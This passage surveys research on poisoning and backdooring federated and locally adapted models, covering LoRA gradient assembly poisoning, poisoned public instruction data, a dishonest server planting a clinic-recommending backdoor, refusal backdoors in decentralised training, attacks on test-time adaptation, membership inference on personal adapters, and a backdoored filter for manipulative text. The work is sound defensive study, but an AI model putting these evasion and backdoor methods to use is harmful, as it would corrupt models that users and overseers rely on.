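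A dishonest client can also exploit this design if the server inspects B and A only separately. Suppose a third client sends B = 1 and A = −1. An honest client has sent each of these values too, so neither looks unusual, but their product is −1, the opposite of what the honest clients want. The averages are now 1/3 and −1/3, so the shared change is −1/9, and one client in three has reversed the direction of training. If the server had averaged the products, the change would have been +1/3.

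### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness, called Gradient Assembly Poisoning. The attacker first trains a target adapter that gives wrong or harmful answers to certain questions and otherwise works normally. In each round, every malicious client sends matrices that pull the two averages towards the target. The client keeps each matrix's distance from the average, and its change since the last round, within the range it expects from honest clients. Each round has only a small effect, but the effects add up because they all move the averages towards the same target.

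The researchers simulated ten clients, two of them malicious, which all took part in every round. The clients trained on a public collection of 15,000 instructions with answers. These are the results without and with the attack:

| Model | Answers with malicious content | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4% → 6.6% | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.4% → 3.7% | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 |
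| LLaMA-33B | 3.1% → 5.1% | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.3% → 5.6% | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0% → 0.7% | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 |

BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so higher is better. A high perplexity usually means less fluent writing.

The attack worked, but the damage was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. At worst, about one answer in 15 contained malicious content. The abstract's increase of "over 800%" refers to LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering, where the malicious share rose from 0.81% to 7.56%. The abstract also reports a fall in BLEU of up to 14.5%, which the text attributes to LLaMA-13B, but the table shows that model's score rising. LLaMA-33B produced 3.1% "malicious" answers without any attack, so the count probably includes some false alarms.

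Dong and colleagues tried three standard detectors, none of which caught more than 1.2% of the malicious submissions. The attack reached its goal in 33 to 42 rounds, compared with 54 to 82 for ordinary data poisoning. But they did not test it against a server that averages or inspects the products, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the mismatch. Separate averaging reduces the weight of the attacker's own product. Two clients in ten supply a fifth of each average, so their product has a weight of 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%, instead of 20%. Another 32% of the weight falls on products of one malicious and one honest matrix, which the attacker only partly controls.

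The researchers suggest inspecting BA as well, but warn that this would sacrifice some of LoRA's efficiency. A simple size check should add little computation. If the rank is 16, the server can calculate the size of BA from two 16-by-16 tables of numbers, without writing out the full matrix.

### Looking for clients that agree too closely

Chen and colleagues developed a filter, also called FedGraph, that compares clients with one another. Honest clients hold different data, so their updates tend to point in different directions. Malicious clients that train the same backdoor send similar updates. FedGraph links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It then describes each client by how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. The server groups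 clients by these three numbers and ignores those outside the main group, which must include more than half of all clients.

The tests used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and five ways of planting a backdoor. In one task, the attackers wanted a Llama 2 model to respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoors worked 44 to 92% of the time without a defence, but they never worked with FedGraph. FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of the honest ones. Two older filters caught less than a quarter of the malicious updates and excluded about half of the honest ones.

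Results on other tasks varied more. The attack success rate with FedGraph reached 21% in one test of getting a model to answer forbidden questions and 18% in one test of making it refuse ordinary requests, although the abstract claims that FedGraph consistently kept the rate below 10%. The evidence that FedGraph preserves normal answers is also weak. The shared model had a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and more than 100,000 with plain averaging or the older filters, so none of these models seems to have written well.

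FedGraph needs access to every client's update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. It also assumes that malicious clients are a minority and resemble one another, so a lone attacker might escape detection. When the clients' data differed strongly, detection fell to 85% on average across the five attacks tested, and to 56% for one of them. Those attacks did not include Gradient Assembly Poisoning, which keeps its matrices within the range of honest clients' matrices.

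### Poisoned examples among honest clients

A filter for malicious clients is of little use when honest clients train on poisoned data. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied an attacker who takes no part in training. The attacker publishes poisoned question-and-answer pairs or submits them to crowdsourcing projects, and organisations collect them without noticing the poisoning. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests by showing it examples of good answers, often relies on data from such sources.

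The experiments used ten clients, two 7-billion-parameter language models, and adapters of rank 4. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a meaningless string such as "cf", and the backdoor added a malicious link to the answer. The backdoor worked at least 93% of the time when 10% of every client's examples carried it, and more than 70% of the time when 2% did. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the share of poisoned examples rose.

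Averaging does not dilute this kind of backdoor. Most of what a client learns is specific to its own data, but every update also contains a small push in the same direction. If each client contributes 0.1 in that direction, the average contains 0.1 too. Concentrating the examples in fewer clients made the attack less effective. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when a single client held them, as 10% of its data, and more than 60% of the time when four clients did.

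Existing defences failed in the experiments only when most clients held poisoned examples, although the abstract calls these defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept the attack's success rate close to zero when fewer than half of clients held such examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found that false data from a small share of an organisation's customers did no harm, but they measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor hardly affects.

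The attacker's main difficulty is getting the same trigger into most clients' data. This is plausible if the clients all add the same public dataset to their own examples, but much harder if each client, such as a hospital, trains only on records its own staff wrote.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this case that removes poisoned examples before training starts. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using only a B matrix in the model's last layer. It then converts these gradients into frequencies, much as image compression does with pixels, and sorts the examples into clusters. Poisoned examples tend to cluster together because they all train the model to give the same response.

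A client cannot always tell which cluster is clean, since poisoned examples may make up most of its data. Each client therefore sends the server the centre of its largest cluster. The server finds the main group among these centres and sends back that group's centre. Each client adds this point to its data, clusters again, and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the point.

In the main test, with 25 clients and 10% of examples poisoned, ProtegoFed found 92 to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 21% to nearly 100%. When no examples were poisoned, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It added about 13 seconds before training.

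ProtegoFed also worked in a test where most of the examples at 60% of the clients were poisoned. It worked because the poisoned examples came from two attackers with different triggers and responses, so the clean clients still formed the largest group. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if poisoned data dominates everywhere. The method assumes that all clients and the server are honest, so it complements a filter such as FedGraph instead of replacing it. In the main tests, every attack used the same fixed sentence as its response. An attacker who varied the wording would probably be harder to detect, since the method looks for examples that train the model to do the same thing.

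### A dishonest server

Neither defence protects the group from the server itself. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai et al., 2026) studies a server that trains the finished model a little further before sending it out. In the main example, a medical model recommends a particular clinic whenever a question ends with "Can you suggest a clinic?"

The server has no client data, and the researchers first tested whether it needs any. They fine-tuned a jointly trained medical model on 200 examples from three different sources. Another language model then scored its normal answers out of 10:

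| Source of the examples | Backdoor success | Quality of normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 7.69 |
| Written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical questions | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only examples that resembled the clients' data produced a reliable backdoor without making the model noticeably worse. To create such examples, the server applies a test similar to DAGER's to the clients' updates to find some of the words they trained on, then prompts a separate language model to write new questions and answers using those words. Unlike the attacks on private text, this does not require reconstructing whole sentences.

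Zhu and colleagues tested this on medical, mental health and legal questions, mostly with four clients. With adapters of rank 1,024, the backdoor worked 88 to 100% of the time on a Llama model and 76 to 100% on a Qwen model. The quality score for normal answers never fell by more than about 0.4 points and often rose, perhaps partly because the invented examples had a polished style. Examining 5% of the updates was enough to reach a success rate of at least 90% on Llama.

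A rank of 1,024 is far higher than the ranks of 4 to 32 in the experiments described above. The researchers chose it because their joint training was unstable at ranks of 256 and below. At rank 512, success on Llama fell to 72–75%. A small adapter reveals fewer words and has less capacity for a backdoor, so these results may not apply to the smaller adapters most groups would use.

Secure aggregation did not help. The backdoor still succeeded 98 to 100% of the time when the server saw only the sum of four or six clients' updates. Adding light noise to the updates left the success rate at 95% or more and roughly halved the quality of normal answers. Clients could look for an unusually large change at the end of training. In tests with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the last change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as a normal one, though a careful server could make it smaller. Further training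 by the client was more effective. In another test with full fine-tuning, 100 steps on a client's own data, with five examples per step, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 8%.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server may have easier options. If it also runs the finished model for the clients, it can add a hidden instruction to every question. The attack makes more sense if each hospital downloads the model and runs it locally, because the server then loses control of the model after the last round. A trusted execution environment would address the problem more directly, since the clients could check beforehand that the server's program only averages their updates.

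### Training without a server

A group can also train without a server. Each participant then sends its adapter to a few neighbours, averages the adapters it receives with its own, and continues training. This removes the risk of a dishonest server but gives a dishonest participant more influence over its neighbours. In a group of 16 with a central server and equal weights, each member's adapter makes up a sixteenth of the average. Without the server, if every participant has three neighbours, an attacker's adapter makes up a quarter of each neighbour's average.

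Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested such a network with one attacker among 16 participants. The attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic" and ignored the adapters it received. After 24 rounds, its neighbours refused 48 to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and dataset, although they had never trained on poisoned examples themselves. In one setting, the worst-affected participant refused 78%, compared with 5% without an attacker. The models' error on ordinary text was almost unchanged.

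The backdoor was hard to notice at first. In the setting the researchers tracked round by round, refusals stayed near the normal level for about ten rounds and then rose sharply. Participants that have absorbed part of the backdoor also pass it on, so the best place to stop it is at the attacker's direct neighbours.

The researchers first adapted an existing filter, AlignIns, which looks for adapters that differ from the others. They applied it to the products BA, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. The adapted filter still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's adapters and rejected more than a third of the honest ones. Inspecting the product is not enough on its own, at least when a participant has only three adapters to compare.

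Biswas and colleagues propose CHORUS, a defence that tests how each adapter behaves. A participant gives the received adapter an example of a refused request and measures how readily it copies the refusal, since backdoored adapters copy it more often. Another test looks for phrases that the adapter has memorised. Neighbours of the same sender share their findings and vote on the results of the refusal test. In the main experiments, CHORUS detected every backdoored adapter, rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones and kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 2.2%. It requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood and makes training take three to four times as long. It was built to find refusals, so a backdoor that recommends a clinic would need different tests.

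### From simulated groups to real ones

All these experiments used simulated participants and public datasets. The groups had between 4 and 25 members, which is realistic for a consortium. The assumption that two to four members in ten are malicious is harder to justify, because each malicious member would be an organisation that had turned against its partners or lost control of its systems. Poisoned public data requires neither, so it is the more plausible threat to a group of trustworthy members.

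The evidence is much weaker for phones, because an attacker is unlikely to control two in ten of them. The server also succeeded despite secure aggregation when sums covered only four or six updates, and a sum over thousands of phones would mix far more text. The results for scattered examples depend less on the size of the group, because a change shared by all clients' updates remains after averaging, however many clients there are. An attacker would still have to get the examples into a similar share of everyone's data.

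Biswas and colleagues also repeated each setting only three times, so chance could have a large effect on their results. For the Qwen model on one dataset, the backdoor worked 63% of the time on average when no defence was used, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. This is good evidence that one participant can infect its neighbours, but a poor basis for predicting how badly a particular group would be affected.

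Real groups would also test the model before using it. Ordinary quality checks would probably have caught Gradient Assembly Poisoning, which more than tripled the number of grammatical errors in ChatGLM-6B's answers. The same checks would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor that leaves normal answers unchanged, unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

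## Models that adapt to the inputs they receive

The backdoors described so far are planted during training. A model that uses test-time adaptation keeps learning from the inputs it receives after release, so an attacker can corrupt a clean model through ordinary use. Most research on this risk concerns image classifiers that process inputs in batches, often of 200 images.

### How one input changes another's result

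One common method recalculates the statistics for batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal z as follows, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

z′ = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the signal's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are parameters learned in training. An ordinary model uses the μ and σ stored during training, but an adapting model replaces them with those of the current batch.

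Suppose a signal has the values 1, 2, 3 and 2.5 for four users' images. The mean is 2.125 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so the fourth user's value becomes (2.5 − 2.125) / 0.74 = 0.51 if γ is 1 and β is 0. Now an attacker adds an image with a value of 9. The mean rises to 3.5 and the standard deviation to 2.83, so the 2.5 becomes −0.35. If a ReLU comes next, it outputs 0.51 in the first case and 0 in the second. The later layers therefore receive a different signal for the fourth user's image, although the image is unchanged.

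The other common method changes parameters to make predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A prediction split 60–40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90–10 has 0.33. For each batch, the model takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy of its predictions, usually by adjusting only γ and β. TENT is the best-known version of this method. Because the method uses no labels, it also makes wrong predictions more confident. If a crafted picture of a dog leads the model to favour "lorry", the step strengthens that prediction and may change the model's predictions for other pictures of dogs.

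A crafted input's effect on the batch statistics ends with the batch. Its effect on γ and β carries over to later batches.

### Attacks on a shared batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, which makes a model misclassify someone else's image without altering that image. The attacker chooses the victim's image and a wrong label, calculates how each pixel of the attacker's own images affects the victim's result through the shared statistics, and adjusts those pixels step by step.

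The researchers tested six adaptation methods on standard image collections with added noise, blur, snow and other distortions. The "C" in the collections' names stands for these corruptions. The table shows how often the victim's image received the label the attacker wanted, depending on the attacker's share of a 200-image batch:

| Dataset | 5% of the batch | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
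| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | About 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | – |

The attack could also lower accuracy for everyone. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other 180 from 43–48% to 70–79%, depending on the method.

This attacker had great advantages. It knew the model's current parameters and could read every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In most tests it could also submit any image, even one that looked unnatural. When it could change each pixel by at most 8 levels on a 255-level brightness scale, which is almost invisible, it needed 32 malicious images instead of 16 for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

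In another attack, TePA, the attacker prepares the inputs on a substitute model. The university HKUST(GZ) (2024) reports that as few as ten of these inputs cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) object that TePA's attacker submits all the inputs before anyone else uses the model. They say earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger.

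Their own attacker knows the original model, which may be public, but not the live model's current parameters. It sees only its own inputs and the model's answers to them. It trains a local copy to give the same answers as the live model, then uses the copy to craft malicious images. It also keeps the model's internal signals for these images close to those for ordinary images, which makes the damage more likely to spread to other users.

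On CIFAR-10-C, the strongest attack raised TENT's error rate on other users' images from 19.7% to 73.9%, well above the 43.8% error rate of a model that never adapted. The error rates of two more cautious methods, CoTTA and ROID, rose by less than three percentage points when the attacker spread its inputs evenly over time, and by less than five when it concentrated them in a short period. On ImageNet-C, concentrated attacks raised these two methods' error rates by almost ten points. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed, which is fair for the cautious methods but not for TENT.

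### Filtering, averaging and resetting

To find out what protects the cautious methods, Su and colleagues added their features to simple entropy minimisation. They used two attacks, one with inputs that make the model confidently wrong and one with inputs that make it very uncertain. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10-C:

| Protection | Confidently wrong inputs | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
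| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, altered copies and slow averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Random resets only | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The filter lets the model learn only from inputs whose predictions have an entropy below 5% of the maximum, which with ten classes means roughly 98% confidence or more. The altered copies are blurred, cropped or otherwise changed versions of each input, and the model learns to classify them consistently. Slow averaging limits each change by using a second model that moves only 0.1% of the way towards the adapting one at each step. The second model's steadier predictions guide the adaptation. Random resets return each parameter to its original value with a probability of 1% per step, so about half of the parameters have been reset after 69 steps.

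The filter did much less against confidently wrong inputs, which pass it by design. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness. When 20% of a batch was malicious, malicious inputs still made up at least 15% of what remained after filtering.

Their defence replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median. In the example above, adding the 9 moves the median only from 2.25 to 2.5, and a value of 900 would move it no further. They prove that a single malicious input can shift a mean without limit, but a median's shift stays bounded as long as less than half of the batch is malicious. The method still computes σ from the average squared distance, because also using a median there substantially reduced accuracy. In the example, σ rises from 0.75 to 3, so the attacker can still shrink everyone else's signals to a quarter of their size.

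Wu and colleagues had instead mixed the batch statistics with the stored ones. If the stored values have a weight of 0.6, an attacker can shift the mean only 40% as far as without mixing. When they also used a model trained to resist crafted images, the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C fell from 100% to about 20%. They warn that an attacker with more images might still succeed.

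### Misclassifying only inputs with a trigger

An attack is easy to notice if it ruins everyone's results or makes the model give the same answer unusually often. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack that affects only images with a trigger, such as a small patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern. The result resembles a backdoor planted during training, but the attacker creates it while the model is in use.

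The attacker works with the original model and its own images, which it repeatedly divides into three groups: some with the trigger, some with small adjustable changes, and some left alone. It adjusts the changes until their effect on the shared statistics pushes the predictions for the triggered images towards the chosen label, while trying to keep the predictions for the untouched images the same. These aims conflicted in 99.9% of the steps. Giving them equal weight reduced the success rate from 91% to 38% in one set of tests, so the method prioritises the first aim.

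The attacker supplied 100 of the 200 images in each batch, the same share as in the study by Su and colleagues. Triggered images from other users made up 5%. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time overall. Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, its success rate was 79–96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67–93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C.

For images without the trigger, the share of predictions in each class stayed close to normal. This makes the attack hard to detect for a service without correct labels, but individual predictions may still have been wrong. If the model mistook ten cats for dogs and ten dogs for cats, the shares would be unchanged. The model also became less consistent when classifying altered copies of the same image, which a monitoring system could check.

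Half of every batch is a lot for one attacker to supply. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the attack's success rate averaged about 60%. When the share was usually near 10%, the success rate was about 38%.

Filtering did not stop the attack, because the crafted images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones. Median statistics lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10-C only to 72–84%. Slow averaging reduced it to about 13%, but the attacker raised it to 41% by blurring, cropping or flipping its images. Nguyen and Nguyen had not designed the attack to overcome slow averaging, so a more specialised attack might succeed more often.

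### Devices that adapt and share

Devices can also adapt their models to their own unlabelled inputs and then combine the results through federated learning. Poisoned inputs on one device can then affect the models on other devices, even though images from different devices are never in the same batch.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the attack by Su and colleagues to this setting. The attacker sees the shared model in each round but no one else's data or updates. It uses past versions of the model to estimate what the other clients will contribute, and crafts inputs that should do harm after averaging. It then feeds these inputs to its own device, which adapts to them and sends the result to the server.

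In the main tests, five of the ten clients were malicious and poisoned half of their inputs. The table gives the accuracy for honest clients under ordinary federated averaging:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| TENT, no attack | 81.2% | 68.1% |
| TENT, attack | 78.0% | 55.2% |
| CoTTA, no attack | 81.6% | 65.9% |
| CoTTA, attack | 74.8% | 50.7% |

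On CIFAR-10-C, honest clients were still much better off adapting. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack removed most of TENT's benefit and left CoTTA worse than no adaptation. CoTTA had resisted the attacks by Su and colleagues, but Iftee and colleagues think it was more vulnerable here because it changes more parameters than TENT.

Something other than the malicious clients probably caused part of CoTTA's drop in accuracy. When clients adapted without sharing anything, so that malicious clients could not affect honest ones, the honest clients' accuracy was still 3.3 points lower on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 points lower on CIFAR-100-C than in the run without attackers. For TENT, these gaps were only 0.1 and 1.4 points, so its results are better evidence that the damage spread through the shared model.

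Overall accuracy under attack was lower with smaller batches. With 200 images per batch, it was 78.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 63.5% on CIFAR-100-C, but with ten it was 71.1% and 47.0%. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to each poisoned image having more influence in a small batch. Small batches also make statistics from unpoisoned batches less reliable and lead to more rounds of sharing, so the comparison does not isolate the attack's effect.

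Three other ways of combining the clients' updates gave almost the same results as ordinary averaging, but none was designed to exclude malicious clients. The share of malicious clients in the experiment is also far above what an attacker could expect to control among millions of phones. The experiment is more relevant to a small group, such as clinics whose scanners adapt to local conditions.

### A single phone, car or camera

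Most of these attacks assume a service that mixes several people's inputs in one batch. On someone's own device, all the inputs come from its sensors and apps. An attacker without access to the device can only influence those inputs through the device's surroundings or content the owner receives.

An attacker may find it easier to supply enough malicious inputs than to control what they look like. A car camera that records 30 frames a second fills a batch of 200 in less than seven seconds, so a roadside poster that stays in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames, or 30% of the batch. But the poster covers only part of each frame, and its size, angle and lighting keep changing. In the experiments, by contrast, the attacker could adjust every pixel of every malicious image separately.

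Printed patterns can fool cameras under real conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printed patches that still worked when filmed in real scenes. *TPatch* (2024) describes a patch with a trigger that lets an attacker target one chosen vehicle instead of every passing car. These attacks try to cause an error while the patch is in view, and they do not show that a patch can change how an adapting model treats later, unrelated images. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that their trigger could be a patch on a real object, but they added it to the images digitally.

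An attacker has more precise control when a model adapts to content. If a phone's photo filter adapted to pictures from messages or websites, a stranger could choose the exact pixels it adapts to. The app might then compress the pictures, which would remove some of the crafted detail.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested conditions closer to those of a single device. Their attacker has no access to the live model and prepares images in advance on a substitute. The test data, a collection called PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each model adapts to a style it has not seen before. Unlike the studies of shared batches, this one counts errors on the attacked images themselves. The table shows accuracy by the share of images attacked:

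| Method | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| TENT with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Most of the damage came from crafted images that would also fool a model that does not adapt. When the attacker altered every image, such a model averaged 37.6% accuracy across the four styles, about ten points more than TENT. Without an attack, both had scored at least 80%.

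SAFER, Koziak and Guo's defence, makes four altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it or removing fine detail. It drops the version whose prediction agrees least with the other four and adapts the model to a weighted average of the remaining predictions. JPEG compression gave most of the same benefit without running the model five times per image, which matters on a phone. SAFER failed against an attack designed to allow for its random alterations, and an attacker who expected compression could probably prepare for that too.

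A single device may not use the vulnerable methods. Consecutive frames from one camera look alike, and Koziak and Guo cite earlier research in which standard adaptation methods failed on such streams. Some other methods adapt to one image at a time and predict each one independently. These methods are usually less accurate, but they avoid the risk of one input affecting another, so Wu and colleagues left them out of their study.

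A device that adapts for months may also get worse even if no one attacks it. *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-time Adaptation* reports that a model's performance can decline as it repeatedly adapts to a long stream of inputs. The paper also describes a simple attack that reuses the model's own incorrect predictions.

Regular resets would help in both cases. A car could store the original model and return to it after every trip, which would erase any harmful changes to the parameters along with the useful ones. Losing the useful changes matters little if the model can adapt to new weather within a few batches, but it would matter more for an assistant that stores notes about its user. Resets do not protect the current batch, because manipulated statistics take effect immediately. To protect it, the car would also need to limit how far a batch can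 shift the statistics, for instance by mixing in the stored values as Wu and colleagues did.

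## A personal assistant that adapts to one user

An assistant on one person's phone or laptop can learn about its owner in two ways. It can train a LoRA adapter on the owner's messages, so its replies pick up the owner's vocabulary and habits. It can also save short text notes, such as "prefers morning flights", and reread them at the start of each session. Neither method needs a training server, so there are no model updates to intercept. An attacker can still target the adapter file, the notes and the text the assistant reads.

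Most of the evidence comes from other settings. Researchers have measured leakage from adapters they trained on public text using data-centre hardware, and have studied saved notes mainly in assistants whose language model runs in the cloud.

### Testing whether a message trained the adapter

Membership inference works here much as the keyboard attack picked out real sentences, by comparing the model before and after training. The attacker runs the adapted model and the original one, which is usually public, on the same message. Each model's loss is its average −log p per word, where p is the probability it gave the word, and the attacker computes

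score = loss under the original model − loss under the adapted model

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the owner wrote either of these messages:

| Message | Original model | Adapted model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at lunch tomorrow" | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| "The biopsy is on Thursday" | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The adapted model predicts the lunch message better than the biopsy message, but the lunch message's score is low because the original model also predicted it well. The adapter has made the words of the biopsy message about three times as likely on average (e^1.1 is about 3), which suggests that it was trained on that message. To choose a threshold for the score, the attacker can first score messages the owner certainly didn't write.

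*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a newer test that uses the same two models but looks only at words the adapted model still fails to predict. It relies on the same kind of gradient as the keyboard attack. A training step raises the correct word's score in proportion to 1 − p, so its effect is clearest where the model was wrong. At those words, the attacker divides the sum of the increases in log p by the sum of the decreases. For example, increases of 0.9 and 0.6 and a decrease of 0.3 give 1.5 / 0.3 = 5, which suggests that the text was used in training.

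### How much adapters leak

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) applied fifteen membership tests to adapters trained on news, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. It measured each test by AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text not used in training, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2 7B, the best test reached 0.765 on the news, 0.721 on the conversations and 0.775 on the medical questions, compared with 0.705, 0.583 and 0.609 for the simple loss comparison above.

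Those adapters were trained for three passes over their data. After ten passes, the best AUC was close to 1, so a phone that trains repeatedly on a small set of messages could produce a much leakier adapter.

AUC does not show how many messages an attacker could identify with confidence. Ilić and colleagues measured this by allowing the test to wrongly flag 1% of texts not used in training. On news articles, the test found 17.6% of the texts used to train a Llama-2 7B adapter, compared with 99.0% when they trained all the model's parameters. With the much smaller GPT-2, it found 1.5% with an adapter and 82.6% with full training.

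E-mails are closer to what a personal assistant would learn from. On the Enron messages, the test found only 1.8% of the training texts for an adapted Gemma-3-1B and 3.4% for Qwen3-14B, while guessing would find 1%. LoRA may not be the reason for these low rates, since the test did no better on a small model whose parameters had all been trained on these e-mails. For some adapters, the test found far more of the training texts, up to 46.7% for Llama-2 on short news items.

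Even at the 17.6% rate, the test would be of limited use in a broad search. If a thief tried 1,000 possible messages and the owner had written ten of them, the test would flag about two of those ten, along with about ten messages the owner never wrote. The test is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular message and knows its wording. But these adapters were each trained on 10,000 texts, and Ilić and colleagues found that the test weakens as the training set grows, so an adapter trained on one person's few hundred messages might leak more.

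### Who could run the test

The attacker needs the adapter, the original model and the probabilities the model gives to each word with and without the adapter. A thief who has unlocked the phone can get all of this, but can also read the messages directly. The adapter adds to the damage mainly if it was trained on messages the owner later deleted.

The adapter may reveal more when someone obtains it without the messages. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that someone with access to a device can take just the adapter, a file of a few megabytes that holds what the model learned from local data. Anyone who receives an unencrypted backup might also get this file, even if the messages are stored elsewhere.

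Phones normally prevent one app from reading another's files, but a program on a laptop can often read everything in its user's account. An app that can only chat with the assistant receives words instead of probabilities, so it can't calculate the loss, but it could still prompt the assistant for information about the user.

### Making an adapter leak less

A personal adapter has to reflect some of what its owner wrote to be useful. Differential privacy can still protect single messages, but it gives less protection to a fact repeated in many of them.

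Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested this protection on adapters for Pythia 1B. One attacker had trained a comparison model on similar text, and the other had only an original, unadapted model. The table shows the AUC:

| Comparison model and data | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on similar text, Enron e-mails | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
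| Trained on similar text, chat dialogues | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Original model, Enron e-mails | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Original model, chat dialogues | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A thief would usually not have text that closely resembles the user's private messages, because such text is hard to find. Against an attacker without it, even the weak privacy guarantee of ε = 8 removed most of the leak.

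Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy degrades a model. Ran and colleagues found that with ε = 10, every test did little better than guessing, but the model's error on unseen text rose by 4 to 15%. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long, and they call the method impractical. Marek and colleagues report that their models still improved at the task they were trained for. A phone that trains overnight while charging might manage the extra computation, but neither group tested this.

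Ran and colleagues prefer two measures with smaller drawbacks. Dropout randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on quality. Excluding two vulnerable types of layer from training lowered the AUC to between 0.62 and 0.65, but made answers to medical questions somewhat worse.

A smaller adapter also leaks less. *JUMP* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Leakage, measured by AUC, rose from 0.512 for the smallest adapter to 0.675 for the largest, and to 0.938 when all parameters were trained. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's adapter with eight numbers that steer shared components. Eight numbers can't store many messages, but the system also relies on the user's history, which still needs protection.

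### Adapters downloaded from strangers

A user may also download an adapter that someone else trained, for example to make a small model better at a particular job. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of these adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) showed how little poisoned data the maker of an adapter needs to plant a backdoor.

Lelle's adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model small enough for many phones, into a filter that flags text written to manipulate an AI system. Poisoned training examples could add a backdoor that made the filter call malicious text harmless when the text referred to an RFC, a type of numbered internet standard. Adding ten poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones had almost no effect, but with 25 the backdoor worked every time. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed at about 96%, the same as without poisoning, so a normal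 quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

The larger, 7-billion-parameter version needed even fewer examples, and just five made the backdoor work 58% of the time. Smaller adapters were harder to backdoor. At rank 8 instead of 16, 25 examples made the backdoor work 53% of the time.

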